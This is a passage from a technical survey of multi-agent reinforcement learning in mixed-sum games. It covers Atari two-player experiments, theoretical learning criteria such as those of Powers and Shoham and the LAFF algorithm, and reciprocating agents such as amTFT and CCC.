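Designers could instead train every member to maximise its own points. An exploiter facing a copier would then learn to cooperate until the last round. But if the league's members had all learned to attack, a newcomer would earn most by attacking too, and cooperation might never appear. So the designers would still need to add cooperative players.

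AlphaStar got its variety of strategies from human games as well as from its league. Every agent began by imitating recordings of those games, which gave it a range of play to start from. Agents for Joust could likewise begin by imitating recordings of people who help each other as well as people who attack.

In 2023, *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* improved the league by giving exploiters specific goals and training agents to model their opponents. Recognising an opponent's strategy would also be useful in a mixed-sum game, but this work was on StarCraft, where opponents do not cooperate.

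### Later studies of the four games

Later researchers mostly avoided the conflict between the players. Lee and colleagues wanted a cooperative version of Space Invaders, so they removed the reward a player received when the other was hit. They also gave both players the sum of their individual rewards. After these changes, neither player could gain at the other's expense.

Lee and colleagues trained several algorithms on Space Invaders, with five runs of each. The highest scores came from MAPPO, which uses information about both players during training but lets each act independently afterwards. An ordinary DQN also did well, and it did no worse with the shared reward than with individual rewards. Lee and colleagues explain that the players don't need to coordinate, because their ships can pass through each other and each player can simply shoot as many aliens as possible. The bonus they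 removed from the game poses a harder problem for cooperation than the shared enemy does.

Saadat and Zhao (2024), in *Enhancing Two-Player Performance Through Single-Player Knowledge Transfer*, tried a different way to make training easier. They first trained a network for 10 million steps on the single-player version of a game, where it could learn to deal with the monsters undisturbed. They then moved it to the two-player version, kept its first two layers fixed and trained the rest by self-play for 20,000 episodes. For comparison, they trained other networks on the two-player version from scratch. Their ten test environments included Space Invaders and Mario Bros but not Joust or Wizard of Wor.

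The table shows the average reward in single episodes at five points in the two-player training. The rewards are clipped, so each scoring event counts as 1.

| Episode | Space Invaders, transferred | Space Invaders, from scratch | Mario Bros, transferred | Mario Bros, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 5,000 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
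| 15,000 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 20,000 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Over the last 100 episodes, the transferred agents' rewards, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, were higher by an average of 0.47 in Space Invaders and 0.26 in Mario Bros. Their two-player training took 12.9 hours instead of 16.6 in Space Invaders and 11.9 instead of 16.4 in Mario Bros. These times exclude the earlier single-player training.

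The scores were very low. In Mario Bros, the average of 0.4 and the reported spread mean that two of the five transferred agents scored once in the final episode and the other three didn't score. One reason is that each episode lasted only 200 steps, or about 13 seconds of play at four frames a step. That also left little time for retaliation or for building cooperation.

In Space Invaders, the agents trained from scratch never did better at these five points than in their first episode, before they had learned anything. This resembles the failure in Joust and Wizard of Wor, but the comparison is loose because the figures come from a few single episodes and the opponent was also learning, so it may have taken a growing share of the aliens. The rewards don't distinguish between shooting an alien and profiting from a hit on the partner, so they can't show whether the agents cooperated. As in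 the 2020 experiment, the training opponents were copies of the agent, and Saadat and Zhao didn't test the agents with separate cooperative and exploitative partners.

A newer benchmark again treats Space Invaders as cooperative. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, released software for comparing algorithms on tasks in which all agents share one goal. Its documentation, PyPI's *PyMARLzoo+*, lists Space Invaders among these tasks and states that the software returns the sum of all agents' rewards, but doesn't mention removing the 200-point bonus.

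Adding the two players' rewards together is enough to remove the conflict, because both players then want the same total. If the bonus is still included, the pair gains 200 points whenever the aliens hit either player. In a game that lasts until the third hit, the bonuses always total 600, so the players have no reason to seek them. Getting hit on purpose would help only if the time limit was about to end the game with lives left over.

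Papadopoulos and colleagues published no results for Space Invaders. Their only Atari results are for the cooperative mode of Entombed, where the best of 11 algorithms averaged 11.1 points and most of the others scored 8 or less. They concluded that none had found an effective policy. Training on a two-player Atari game can therefore go badly even when the players' interests agree completely, as they do in this mode. This is another reason not to assume that mixed interests alone caused the failures in Joust and Wizard of Wor.

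The same software can load Joust and Wizard of Wor with their separate rewards, but there appear to be no published training results for either game from 2025 or 2026.

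## What can be guaranteed against an unknown opponent

Theorists have studied this problem in much simpler games than Joust. Two players usually face the same small payoff table every round, both know the table, and each sees what the other has done. The ten-round monster game is one such game. In these games, researchers can sometimes prove what a learning rule will earn, even when the agent doesn't know who it is playing.

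### Assuming a friend or a foe

Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, offered one rule for helpful opponents and another for harmful ones. Both extend Q-learning, the method behind DQN. Here the estimated value, Q(s, a, b), depends on the opponent's action b as well as on the situation s and the agent's own action a. After each step, the agent moves this estimate towards the reward r it has just received plus the value V of the new situation s′:

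Q(s, a, b) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, b) + α [r + γV(s′)]

The number α sets the speed of learning, and γ discounts later rewards, like the 0.99 in DQN's target. The two rules differ in how they calculate V:

- Friend: V(s) = max over a and b of Q(s, a, b)
- Foe: V(s) = max over π, min over b, of Σₐ π(a) Q(s, a, b)

Under the Friend rule, the agent assumes that the opponent will take the action that is best for the agent, and under the Foe rule, the one that is worst. A Foe agent therefore chooses the probabilities π of its own actions to make the worst case as good as possible.

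Someone has to tell the agent which rule applies, because neither rule includes a way to find out. In the monster game, a Friend agent attacks in every round because it takes a "friend" to be an opponent who will keep fighting the monster and let it collect 4 points each time. A Foe agent also attacks, expecting 1 point. Neither rule leads the agent to fight the monster alongside a reciprocator for 3 points a round.

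### Why playing safe is not enough

The most an agent can be sure of averaging, whatever the opponent does, is its security value:

V_security = max over π, min over σ, of E[u(π, σ)]

where π is the agent's strategy, σ the opponent's and u the agent's reward in one round. In the monster game the security value is 1, and an agent gets it by always attacking. In a two-player zero-sum game, no agent can expect more than its security value from an opponent that plays perfectly. In a mixed-sum game it may be much less than the players could earn together, such as the 3 points that two reciprocators get.

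Playing an equilibrium strategy has a similar weakness. Mutual attack is the only equilibrium in a single round of the monster game, and it also pays 1. Other games have several equilibria, and an agent can't be sure that its opponent has picked the same one. An example is Chicken, in which each player either dares or yields:

| | Opponent dares | Opponent yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent dares** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
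| **Agent yields** | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

The players are in equilibrium when one dares and the other yields. But if each dares because it prefers the equilibrium in which the other yields, both get nothing. They would average 2.5 each by taking turns to dare.

A third approach is to keep regret low. In its usual form, regret is what the best single action would have earned against the opponent's actual moves, minus what the agent earned. Suppose an agent fights the monster beside a reciprocator for ten rounds and earns 30. Attacking every round would have earned 40 against the same moves, so the agent's regret is 10. An agent that always attacks the reciprocator earns only 13, but its regret is zero, because no single action would have earned more against the reciprocator's moves. Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, trace this perverse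 result to regret treating the opponent's moves as fixed, which ignores that the agent's own attacks provoked the retaliation.

### Three criteria for a good learner

Powers and Shoham proposed to judge a learner by the average reward it earns, whatever actions it uses to get there. They set three requirements, where ε is a small permitted shortfall:

- Targeted optimality: against any opponent in a chosen target class, the agent averages at least V_BR − ε, where V_BR is what the best response to that opponent would average.
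- Compatibility: against a copy of itself, it averages at least V_selfPlay − ε. To find V_selfPlay, take every equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players, and pick the one that is worst for the agent.
- Safety: against anyone at all, it averages at least V_security − ε.

After a learning period, the agent must meet each requirement with probability at least 1 − δ. The length of that period may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the game.

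In Chicken, suppose the target class is stationary opponents, which use the same probabilities in every round. The agent must then average at least the following, less ε:

| Opponent | Criterion | Required average |
|---|---|---|
| Always yields | Targeted optimality | 4 |
| Dares half the time | Targeted optimality | 2 |
| Always dares | Targeted optimality | 1 |
| Copy of the agent | Compatibility | 1 |
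| Anyone else | Safety | 1 |

The compatibility requirement is weak. In the monster game the required payoff is also 1, so two agents that attack each other forever would pass. *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (Powers, Shoham and Vu, 2006) therefore requires instead that two copies of an agent reach a result that can't be improved for one without making the other worse off. This rules out mutual attack. In Chicken it also rules out both agents always yielding, since taking turns is better for both.

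Powers and Shoham also built an algorithm, MetaStrategy, that meets their original criteria for stationary opponents. It begins as a bully, playing the fixed strategy that would earn it the most if the opponent gave in. In Chicken, that means daring. It keeps this strategy if it works, and switches to a best response if the opponent looks stationary or won't give in. Whenever its average payoff drops below the security value, it plays safe.

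But a bully can use the same trick on MetaStrategy. An opponent that dares in every round looks stationary, and the best response is to yield, so the bully gets 4 points a round and MetaStrategy gets 1. Powers and Shoham saw this happen in their tournament, where MetaStrategy otherwise did very well.

Meeting the safety criterion can expose an agent to bullying. Powers and colleagues explain that if an agent knows its opponent in Chicken will insist on an average payoff of at least 1, it can dare forever, because the opponent can get 1 only by yielding. Two learners that both meet the criterion can therefore never be best responses to each other in this game.

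These guarantees also require long matches and are not useful over ten rounds. MetaStrategy's learning period grows with the cube of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted shortfall, so halving ε makes the period eight times as long. Powers and Shoham ran matches of 200,000 rounds and scored only the last 20,000.

### How one test can ruin every later option

A stationary opponent never retaliates, so the target class above leaves out reciprocators. Powers and Shoham's follow-up paper, *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, widened the class to opponents whose moves depend on the last k rounds. Against these opponents, the best response may no longer be available by the time the agent learns what it was.

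Powers and colleagues give an example with two possible opponents, and it also works in the monster game. One opponent, Grim, fights the monster until the agent attacks once, and then attacks for ever. The other is its mirror image, which fights the monster until the agent *fights* once, and then attacks for ever. The agent should always fight beside Grim and always attack the mirror image, but it has to make its first move before it knows which one it is facing. The table shows the best average it can still reach in a long match after that move.

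| Agent's first move | With Grim | With the mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | 3 | 1 |
| Attack | 1 | 4 |

The agent can tell which opponent it is playing from the opponent's move in round two. If the agent's first move was wrong, knowing this doesn't help, because the opponent will now attack no matter what the agent does. No learning rule can therefore average 3 with Grim and also 4 with the mirror image. An agent that tosses a coin for its first move can expect to average 2 with Grim and 2.5 with the mirror image.

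Powers and Shoham suggest two ways around this. One is to narrow the target class, for instance to opponents that always have some chance of taking each action, so that no punishment has to last forever. The other is to lower the target to the best average the agent can still reach after its opening moves. For example, an agent that has triggered Grim's punishment then needs to average only 1.

Even so, learning can be very slow. A round of the monster game has four possible results, so an opponent that remembers five rounds can respond differently to each of 1,024 histories. With a memory of ten rounds, there are more than a million. The agent may have to sample a large share of these histories to find the best response.

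### How LAFF searches for the right response

*Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) presents LAFF (Lead and Follow Fairly), an algorithm designed to adapt to different opponents without rewarding those that try to exploit it.

LAFF needs a definition of a fair result. It uses the egalitarian bargaining solution, which makes the smaller of the two players' gains over their security values as large as possible. In the monster game this means that both players fight, for 3 points each. In Chicken, the players use a coin toss that both can see to decide who dares, and average 2.5 each. (DiGiovanni and Tewari use the same Chicken table with every payoff divided by four.)

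LAFF also needs a standard for judging its own performance, and this depends on the opponent. Its regret after T rounds is

R(T) = Tμ − (total reward earned)

where μ is a benchmark for one of three classes of opponent:

- A bounded-memory opponent follows a fixed rule based on the last few rounds. The benchmark is what the best response to that rule would average.
- A follower learns a best response to the agent once the agent settles down. If it insists on a fair share, the benchmark is the agent's own fair share. If it will accept anything, the benchmark is the most that the agent can push it into conceding, which is 4 in Chicken.
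- An adversarial opponent may do anything. The benchmark is the security value.

LAFF works through a list of strategies, starting with those that could earn the most, instead of directly identifying the opponent's class. The targets below are for Chicken.

| Step | Strategy | Target average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learn a best response | 4 |
| 2 | Dare and wait for the opponent to yield | 4 |
| 3 | Learn a best response | 2.5 |
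| 4 | Propose the fair result and enforce it | 2.5 |
| 5 | Learn a best response | 1 |
| 6 | Play safe | none |

After each block of rounds, LAFF compares its average for the current step with the target. It moves to the next step only if the average is too low for bad luck to explain, and it allows less for luck as evidence accumulates.

Against an opponent that copies its last move, LAFF can't average 4, so it should leave the first two steps. In step 3 it can learn to alternate between daring and yielding, which earns 4 and 1 in turn, an average of 2.5, so LAFF stays in step 3. An opponent that best-responds to LAFF's past behaviour will yield in step 2, and LAFF will keep daring.

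### When LAFF punishes, and what it guarantees

A plain best-response learner would yield to an opponent that always dares. LAFF has two checks to prevent this. It tests whether its own average reward is clearly below a fairness threshold while it is learning a best response. DiGiovanni and Tewari set this threshold at LAFF's fair share in their experiments. It also tests whether the opponent is earning more than its own fair share while LAFF is playing safe. If either is true, LAFF starts enforcing the fair result.

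To do so, it plays its own half of the fair result. If the opponent departs from the other half, LAFF may hold the opponent down to its security value for up to K rounds. This is enough of a deterrent if

Ku ≥ Kv + r + ε

where u is the opponent's fair share, v is its security value, r is the most it can gain by departing once, and ε is now a safety margin. In the monster game, u is 3, v is 1 and r is 1, so a single round of punishment is enough for any margin up to 1.

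In Chicken, LAFF needs no extra punishment. It dares or yields according to the coin flip, so an opponent that always dares gets 4 points in half the rounds and nothing in the rest. That opponent averages 2, less than the 2.5 it would get by cooperating. LAFF also loses out, averaging 0.5 when it could have had 1 by always yielding.

DiGiovanni and Tewari proved two guarantees that hold with high probability. The first is that LAFF's regret against its target classes over T rounds grows roughly in proportion to T^(2/3), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Halving that shortfall takes a match about eight times as long. The second, which they call non-exploitability, is that an opponent who holds LAFF well below the fairness threshold will average no more than its own fair share in the long run, provided that the fair result is enforceable.

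LAFF gives up some safety in exchange. Its guarantee of reaching the security value excludes opponents that would earn more than their fair share while LAFF played safe, because LAFF punishes them.

DiGiovanni and Tewari tested LAFF against seven other algorithms in 11 games, with 50 matches of 200,000 rounds for each pairing and rewards between 0 and 1. As first player, a bully averaged 0.91 against ordinary Q-learning but only 0.61 against LAFF. A second copy of LAFF averaged 0.77 as first player against LAFF, more than any other algorithm did, so someone who expects to meet LAFF has a good reason to use it too. But a bully paired with a Q-learner is also stable, because neither side would do better by switching algorithm, and two people who both choose the bully average less than 0.5.

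The results didn't fully match the theory. In three games, LAFF's regret kept growing steadily against some opponents it should have handled, perhaps because the allowance for bad luck is hard to set. The proofs also assume that both players know every payoff. An agent in Space Invaders doesn't start with a payoff table, and it must detect a saboteur within three shared lives.

### When two fair players disagree

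The egalitarian solution is only one idea of fairness. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied what happens when agents that have learned different ideas meet. In their simplest game, two players want to go to the same concert:

| | Player 2 picks Bach | Player 2 picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
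| **Player 1 picks Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The players get the higher total payoff if they both go to the Bach concert, and equal payoffs if they both go to the Stravinsky concert. If player 1's agent aims for the highest total and player 2's agent aims for equality, they go to different concerts and get nothing, although both are trying to cooperate. In experiments with this game and a more complex one, cooperation fell sharply when the agents had trained on different principles.

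LAFF can have the same problem. By its standard, player 1's fair share of the concert game is about 2.44 points and player 2's is about 1.78. A LAFF agent in player 1's seat would treat an opponent that always picks Stravinsky as an exploiter, because it offers player 1 only 2 points. DiGiovanni and Tewari acknowledge that a fixed threshold can hinder cooperation with agents that follow other reasonable standards.

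Stastny and colleagues tried giving each agent a list of principles it would accept. If the opponent appeared to be following a different principle, the agent picked again from its list, and it punished only behaviour it couldn't explain as a disagreement over principles. Coordination failed only when the two lists had no principle in common.

This flexibility makes an agent exploitable, because a flexible agent ends up with whatever a stubborn one insists on. The table shows the average payoffs for the concert game, assuming two flexible agents settle on each concert half the time.

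| | Player 2's agent is flexible | Player 2's agent insists on Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1's agent is flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1's agent insists on Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The people choosing the agents are now playing a version of Chicken. Each does best by choosing a stubborn agent if the other chooses a flexible one, but both get nothing if both choose stubborn agents. An agent that cooperates on more terms also accepts worse ones, and Stastny and colleagues regard this trade-off between robust cooperation and exploitability as fundamental.

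### Why no learner can cooperate with every partner

Learning can fail even when the players want exactly the same thing. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, consider a learner, Alice, and her partner, Bob. Each picks one of N actions in every round, and Alice gets 1 point if the actions match and 0 otherwise.

Bob is forgiving if, whatever Alice has done before, her long-run average payoff will settle at a level that depends only on her current action once she sticks to it for good. This excludes opponents like Grim. Loftin and Oliehoek compared Alice's average payoff with what she would have got by sticking to the best action from the start, taking Bob's reactions into account. They proved that for every learning rule Alice might use, there is a forgiving Bob against whom she falls short of this benchmark.

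Suppose there are ten actions and Alice's rule eventually settles on one. Bob can act at random until she has almost certainly settled. From then on, he matches her if she plays the action she was least likely to choose, and otherwise keeps acting at random. Alice will probably average 0.1, although the action she neglected would have given her 1.

If Alice's rule never stops experimenting, Bob can work out how long she is likely to stay with each action. He acts at random for that long and would start matching her only afterwards. Alice nearly always switches too soon, so she again averages about 0.1, although any of the ten actions would have given her 1 if she had kept to it.

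Some rules settle down only some of the time. To cover every case, Loftin and Oliehoek proved that Alice's average shortfall can always be made to reach at least

½ [(N − 2)/N − δ]²

where δ can be as small as Bob likes. This comes to about 0.06 for three actions and 0.32 for ten, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of actions grows.

Bob looks contrived because he has to know Alice's learning rule and plan around it. For some rules, his plan may be impossible for any computer program to carry out. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable learner could succeed with every computable forgiving partner.

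But ordinary learners can cause a milder form of the same problem. Suppose there are only two actions, and Bob plays the best response to the whole record of Alice's past moves. If Alice has played the first action 1,000 times, she must play the second more than 1,000 times before Bob follows her. If she tried it for only 500 rounds, she would wrongly conclude that it doesn't work. Algorithms that test each option for a limited time have guarantees only with partners that respond soon enough.

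The theorem is consistent with the guarantees for MetaStrategy and LAFF. Both are designed to play well against certain classes of opponent, and the Bob who defeats Alice is outside those classes. Against him they guarantee only the security value, which is 1/N in this game.

### Regret that counts the opponent's reactions

In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) look for conditions under which an agent can do well against opponents that react to its actions. They measure this by Repeated Policy Regret, the difference between what the agent earned and what the best alternative strategy would have earned with the opponents reacting to it.

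In the monster game, this measure reverses the earlier ranking of the two agents that met a reciprocator. The best alternative is to fight for nine rounds and attack in the tenth, which earns 31. The agent that always attacked earned 13, so its regret rises from 0 to 18. The agent that always fought earned 30, so its regret falls from 10 to 1.

Without limits on what the players can remember, the new measure is the same as the one Loftin and Oliehoek used, and in the worst case regret grows in proportion to the length of the match. Liu and colleagues showed that worst-case regret can grow more slowly only if there are limits on how much the opponents and the alternative strategy can remember, and on how much the alternative strategy can change during the match. Roughly, players must behave similarly after similar histories.

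Some earlier work on reactive opponents compared the agent only with fixed actions and assumed that opponents barely responded to recent moves. Liu and colleagues went further by letting both the opponents and the strategy the agent is compared with respond to past play and change over time. They also proved that if all players keep this kind of regret low, they can learn certain equilibria of the repeated game, which may bring higher rewards than those of a single round. In experiments on games such as Stag Hunt, where two hunters do best if they trust each other to hunt large prey, their methods led to more cooperation and higher rewards.

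Their algorithms still rely on strong assumptions. One needs a subroutine that can solve a hard optimisation problem on demand. Another works directly only if the opponents change their strategies slowly, and a third minimises a simplified version of the regret.

Computing time may set a further limit. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) studies learners that an opponent cannot manipulate for its own gain. It proves that if one learner could achieve this quickly in every game, it would also provide a fast way to approximate Nash equilibria for any two-player payoff table. That problem is PPAD-complete, which theorists take as strong evidence that no fast general method exists.

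## Agents that cooperate until they are exploited

The learning rules in the previous section rely on a payoff table, which clearly shows which action is an attack. In a video game, a step to the left can be harmless or the start of a theft, and the harm may come many steps later. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) introduces approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), a method for building an agent that reciprocates and can play such games from the pixels on the screen. The agent judges an opponent's action by how much the opponent stands to gain from it.

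### Coins and the modified Pong

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested amTFT on two games. In one, Coins, a red and a blue player move around a five-by-five grid where red and blue coins appear one at a time. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points, so the combined reward falls by 1. Two players who grab every coin they can reach will average about zero, so both do better if each takes only its own colour.

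The second game is Atari Pong with different rewards. A player who scores gets 1 point and the other loses 2, so each score lowers their combined total by 1. They do best together by keeping the ball in play.

Neither game has a shared enemy. To cooperate, the players only have to avoid harming each other, whereas in Joust or Mario Bros they can also divide up the work. The results therefore show how well an agent detects and punishes exploitation, but they show little about teamwork.

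Researchers still use Coins. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) uses a version with two coins, a three-by-three board and 16-step episodes. But in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023) consider the game inadequate for studying long interactions because very simple strategies can succeed in it.

### How the agent keeps its account

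Self-play doesn't reliably produce agents that reciprocate, even in simple games. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained agents on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a memory of the previous round, which is enough to copy an opponent's last move. The agents reliably learned to cooperate only when the reward for defecting was so low that cooperating earned a higher reward in every round.

So the researchers wrote the rule for reciprocating themselves and used learning for its components:

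1. Train a selfish policy by self-play, with each player learning from its own reward.
2. Train a cooperative policy by self-play, with each player learning from the sum of both rewards.
3. Start the match with the cooperative policy. After each action by the opponent, check whether the cooperative policy would have chosen the same one.
4. If not, estimate what the opponent gained. The agent simulates many continuations that begin with the opponent's actual action and many that begin with the recommended one. Both players cooperate from then on. The gain is the difference in the opponent's average reward.
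5. Add the gain to a running account.
6. When the account passes a threshold, play the selfish policy for long enough to cost the opponent more than it gained. Then clear the account and cooperate again.

In symbols, the gain D and the account W are

D = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a*)

W ← W + D

where a is the opponent's action in situation s, a* is the recommended action, and Q is the reward that the opponent can expect if both players cooperate afterwards. Once W exceeds the threshold T, the agent chooses a number of punishing turns, k, such that

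V(cooperate) − V(punish for k turns) > αW

Here V is the opponent's expected reward in each case. The factor α is greater than 1, so that exploitation leads to a net loss.

Suppose T is 1.5, α is 2, and each turn of punishment lowers the opponent's score by 0.1 points. A match of Coins might go as follows.

| Opponent's action | Gain (D) | Account (W) | Agent's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes its own coin | 0 | 0 | Cooperate |
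| Uses an unexpected but equally good route | 0 | 0 | Cooperate |
| Takes the agent's coin | 1.0 | 1.0 | Cooperate |
| Takes another of the agent's coins | 0.9 | 1.9 | Punish |

The punishment must take away more than 3.8 points, so it lasts 39 turns and takes away 3.9. The opponent gained 1.9 points from the thefts, so it ends up 2 points worse off than if it had not stolen. An opponent that stops after the first theft keeps the point it gained, because the account never reaches the threshold.

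The second row shows why the agent measures gains instead of comparing actions. Two cooperative players may take different routes to the same coin, so an agent that treated every unexpected step as defection would soon punish a cooperative partner.

### Match-ups with cooperators, exploiters and copies

Lerer and Peysakhovich paired amTFT with agents that always played the cooperative policy, agents that always played the selfish one, and copies of itself. They also tested a version of Grim, which switched permanently to the selfish policy as soon as the opponent made an unexpected move. Each pairing played 1,000 matches. The table shows the average returns in Coins.

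| Agent | With a cooperator | With an exploiter | With a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 68 | −56 | 68 |
| Exploiter | 109 | 2 | 2 |
| amTFT | 69 | −14 | 63 |
| Grim | 109 | 2 | 2 |

They summarised the results with three measures:

- **SelfMatch** is the agent's return with a copy of itself. For amTFT it was 63, close to the 68 that two cooperators earned.
- **Safety** is the agent's return with an exploiter minus what an exploiter earns in the same position. For amTFT it was −14 − 2 = −16, compared with −58 for the cooperator.
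- **IncentC** is what a partner earns by cooperating with the agent minus what it earns by exploiting it. With amTFT, a cooperator earned 65 and an exploiter 32, so the incentive to cooperate was 33. With an agent that always cooperated, it was −41.

Grim did no better than the exploiter because it mistook harmless differences in play for attacks, even when it met a copy of itself.

If the only opponents were fixed cooperators and fixed exploiters, the selfish policy would be the best choice for an agent that cares only about its own score. It earns 40 points more than amTFT with a cooperator and 16 more with an exploiter. The advantage of amTFT appears when the opponent reciprocates: it earns 63 with another amTFT agent, while an exploiter earns only 32. Suppose a share r of opponents use amTFT and the rest are exploiters. Then amTFT has the higher expected return when

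63r − 14(1 − r) > 32r + 2(1 − r)

which means that r must be above 16/47, or about 34%. Adding unconditional cooperators to the mix raises this threshold, because amTFT doesn't take advantage of them.

The Pong results support the same conclusion but are less certain. Two amTFT agents averaged −2, compared with −1 for two cooperators and −7 for two exploiters. In their summary, Lerer and Peysakhovich report an incentive of 2.5 points to cooperate with amTFT, but in their full list of match-ups, cooperators and exploiters both average −4 against it, which would mean there is no incentive. In a later test of the same trained agents, the incentive was 2.6 points.

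### When the agent sees only its own reward

An amTFT agent has to see what its opponent does. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) dropped this requirement in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*. Their agent, CCC, cooperates as long as its own total reward is high enough and otherwise plays selfishly.

In a game called Fishery, two players live on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Young fish appear on each side and mature as they swim across to the other. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so a cooperative player lets the young fish go. A player who catches a young fish gains 1 point but deprives its partner of up to 3.

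The agent finds its threshold by simulating games with a cooperative partner and with an exploiter:

T = (1 − α)R_CC + αR_CD

R_CC is a low total for this point in a game with a cooperator, for example one that the agent exceeds in nine out of ten such games. R_CD is its average total with an exploiter. Suppose these are 90 and 40, and α is 0.05, the value in the Fishery example. The threshold is then 87.5. The agent leaves young fish alone if it has earned 95, but catches them too if it has earned 80.

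The agent starts cooperating again once its total is back above the threshold. A partner can speed this up by giving it extra reward, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize". In Fishery, CCC kept cooperating with cooperators and soon protected itself against exploiters.

But a low total can also result from bad luck. If few fish happen to appear, the agent may punish a partner who did nothing wrong. Luck can also hide exploitation, as Peysakhovich and Lerer showed with a riskier version of Pong. A player who was scored against had a 10% chance of losing 20 points and otherwise lost nothing. The average loss was still 2 points, but if an exploiter scored five times, there was a 59% chance that its partner would lose no points.

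The table compares the two methods in matches of Pong.

| Measure | CCC, ordinary Pong | amTFT, ordinary Pong | CCC, risky Pong | amTFT, risky Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfMatch | 0 | −1.6 | −0.2 | −3.6 |
| Safety | −4.6 | −5.2 | −12.2 | −3.1 |
| IncentC | 3.3 | 2.6 | −5.7 | 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, the simpler method did at least as well on all three measures. In risky Pong, an opponent earned more by exploiting CCC than by cooperating with it. The risky matches lasted 1,000 steps, and CCC would do better in longer ones because luck evens out.

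People also confuse bad luck with bad intentions. In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009), one player divided $10 by choosing one of three dice. One die favored a selfish split, one a fair split and one a generous split, but any die could produce any of the three. The second player knew which die the first had chosen, but according to Peysakhovich and Lerer, the second player's response still depended heavily on how the die landed.

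Space Invaders would be hard for CCC because the aliens hit the agent even when its partner cooperates, so the agent's score alone can't show whether the partner was to blame.

### Simulators, false alarms and feuds

The most practical objection to amTFT is that it must run a simulator during the match. A learned model of Q can replace the simulator, but its small errors add up in the account, and it must also be accurate for actions that cooperative players never take. Lerer and Peysakhovich successfully trained such a model in Coins on a mixture of cooperative, selfish and random play, though it was less efficient than simulation. CCC also needs a simulator, but it can calculate its thresholds before the match.

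*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for simulated games. Its agent learns to predict how the opponent will respond to each of its actions. It then estimates the opponent's reward by swapping the players' roles in its own value function, which assumes that both players have the same actions and similar goals. The agent keeps a running total of how much it has lost compared with playing a cooperator, whereas amTFT tracks how much the opponent has gained.

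Morri and colleagues tested the agent on a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the monster game. A version that always cooperated earned 0.7 points a round against a self-interested learner, which earned 3.7. When the agent could switch to punishment, the two earned a combined 5.99 out of a possible 6.

Punishment was less useful in a game where players must clean a river for no reward so that apples will grow. The combined reward averaged 18 when the agent always cooperated and 16 when it could punish, but the results varied too much to rank the two with confidence. This matters for games with a shared enemy, where a weak result may come from poor teamwork that punishment won't fix.

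False alarms are a second weakness. Raising the threshold T makes them rarer but lets an opponent gain more by defecting before the agent reacts. Raising α discourages defection but makes each false alarm more harmful. The loss was small in Coins, where two amTFT agents each earned only 5 points less than two cooperators. A better model of the opponent may also help. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2025) describes an agent that reasons about other players' minds and sustained cooperation across more environments and levels of noise than earlier strategies.

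A false alarm can also lead two amTFT agents to retaliate against each other repeatedly, because the algorithm does not distinguish a justified punishment from an attack. If one agent punishes the other by mistake, the second records the punishment as exploitation and punishes back. By then the first may have returned to cooperation, so it records the retaliation as new exploitation.

Researchers have proposed several remedies for the same problem in tit for tat. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes one version that retaliates only after two defections in a row and another that randomly forgives some defections. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of cooperation through cumulative reciprocity*, studied players that count how often each side has cooperated and keep cooperating while the difference is small, so a single accident has no effect.

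In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) adapted the amTFT account to run in both directions. If the opponent makes the agent lose 2 points, the balance falls to −2, and the agent gets a bonus in training for harming the opponent in return. Once the agent has done 2 points of harm, the balance returns to zero and the bonus stops.

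The opposite problem is an exploiter that keeps defecting despite being punished. It can take advantage of amTFT each time amTFT finishes a punishment and cooperates again. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest increasing α after each punishment so that later punishments last longer.

### Fines that stop when they don't work

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) adds fines to the game. A player who imposes a fine also loses some of its own reward. Agents using this method punish a stubborn exploiter less.

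The agent trains a network to assign each of another player's possible actions a probability of being the one that would hurt the agent's own reward most. If there are five actions, any with a probability above 20% counts as a defection, and a higher probability brings a larger penalty. In a game where players contribute to a common fund, those who gave nothing got the full penalty, those who gave a little got 70–79% of it, and those who gave their full share got none.

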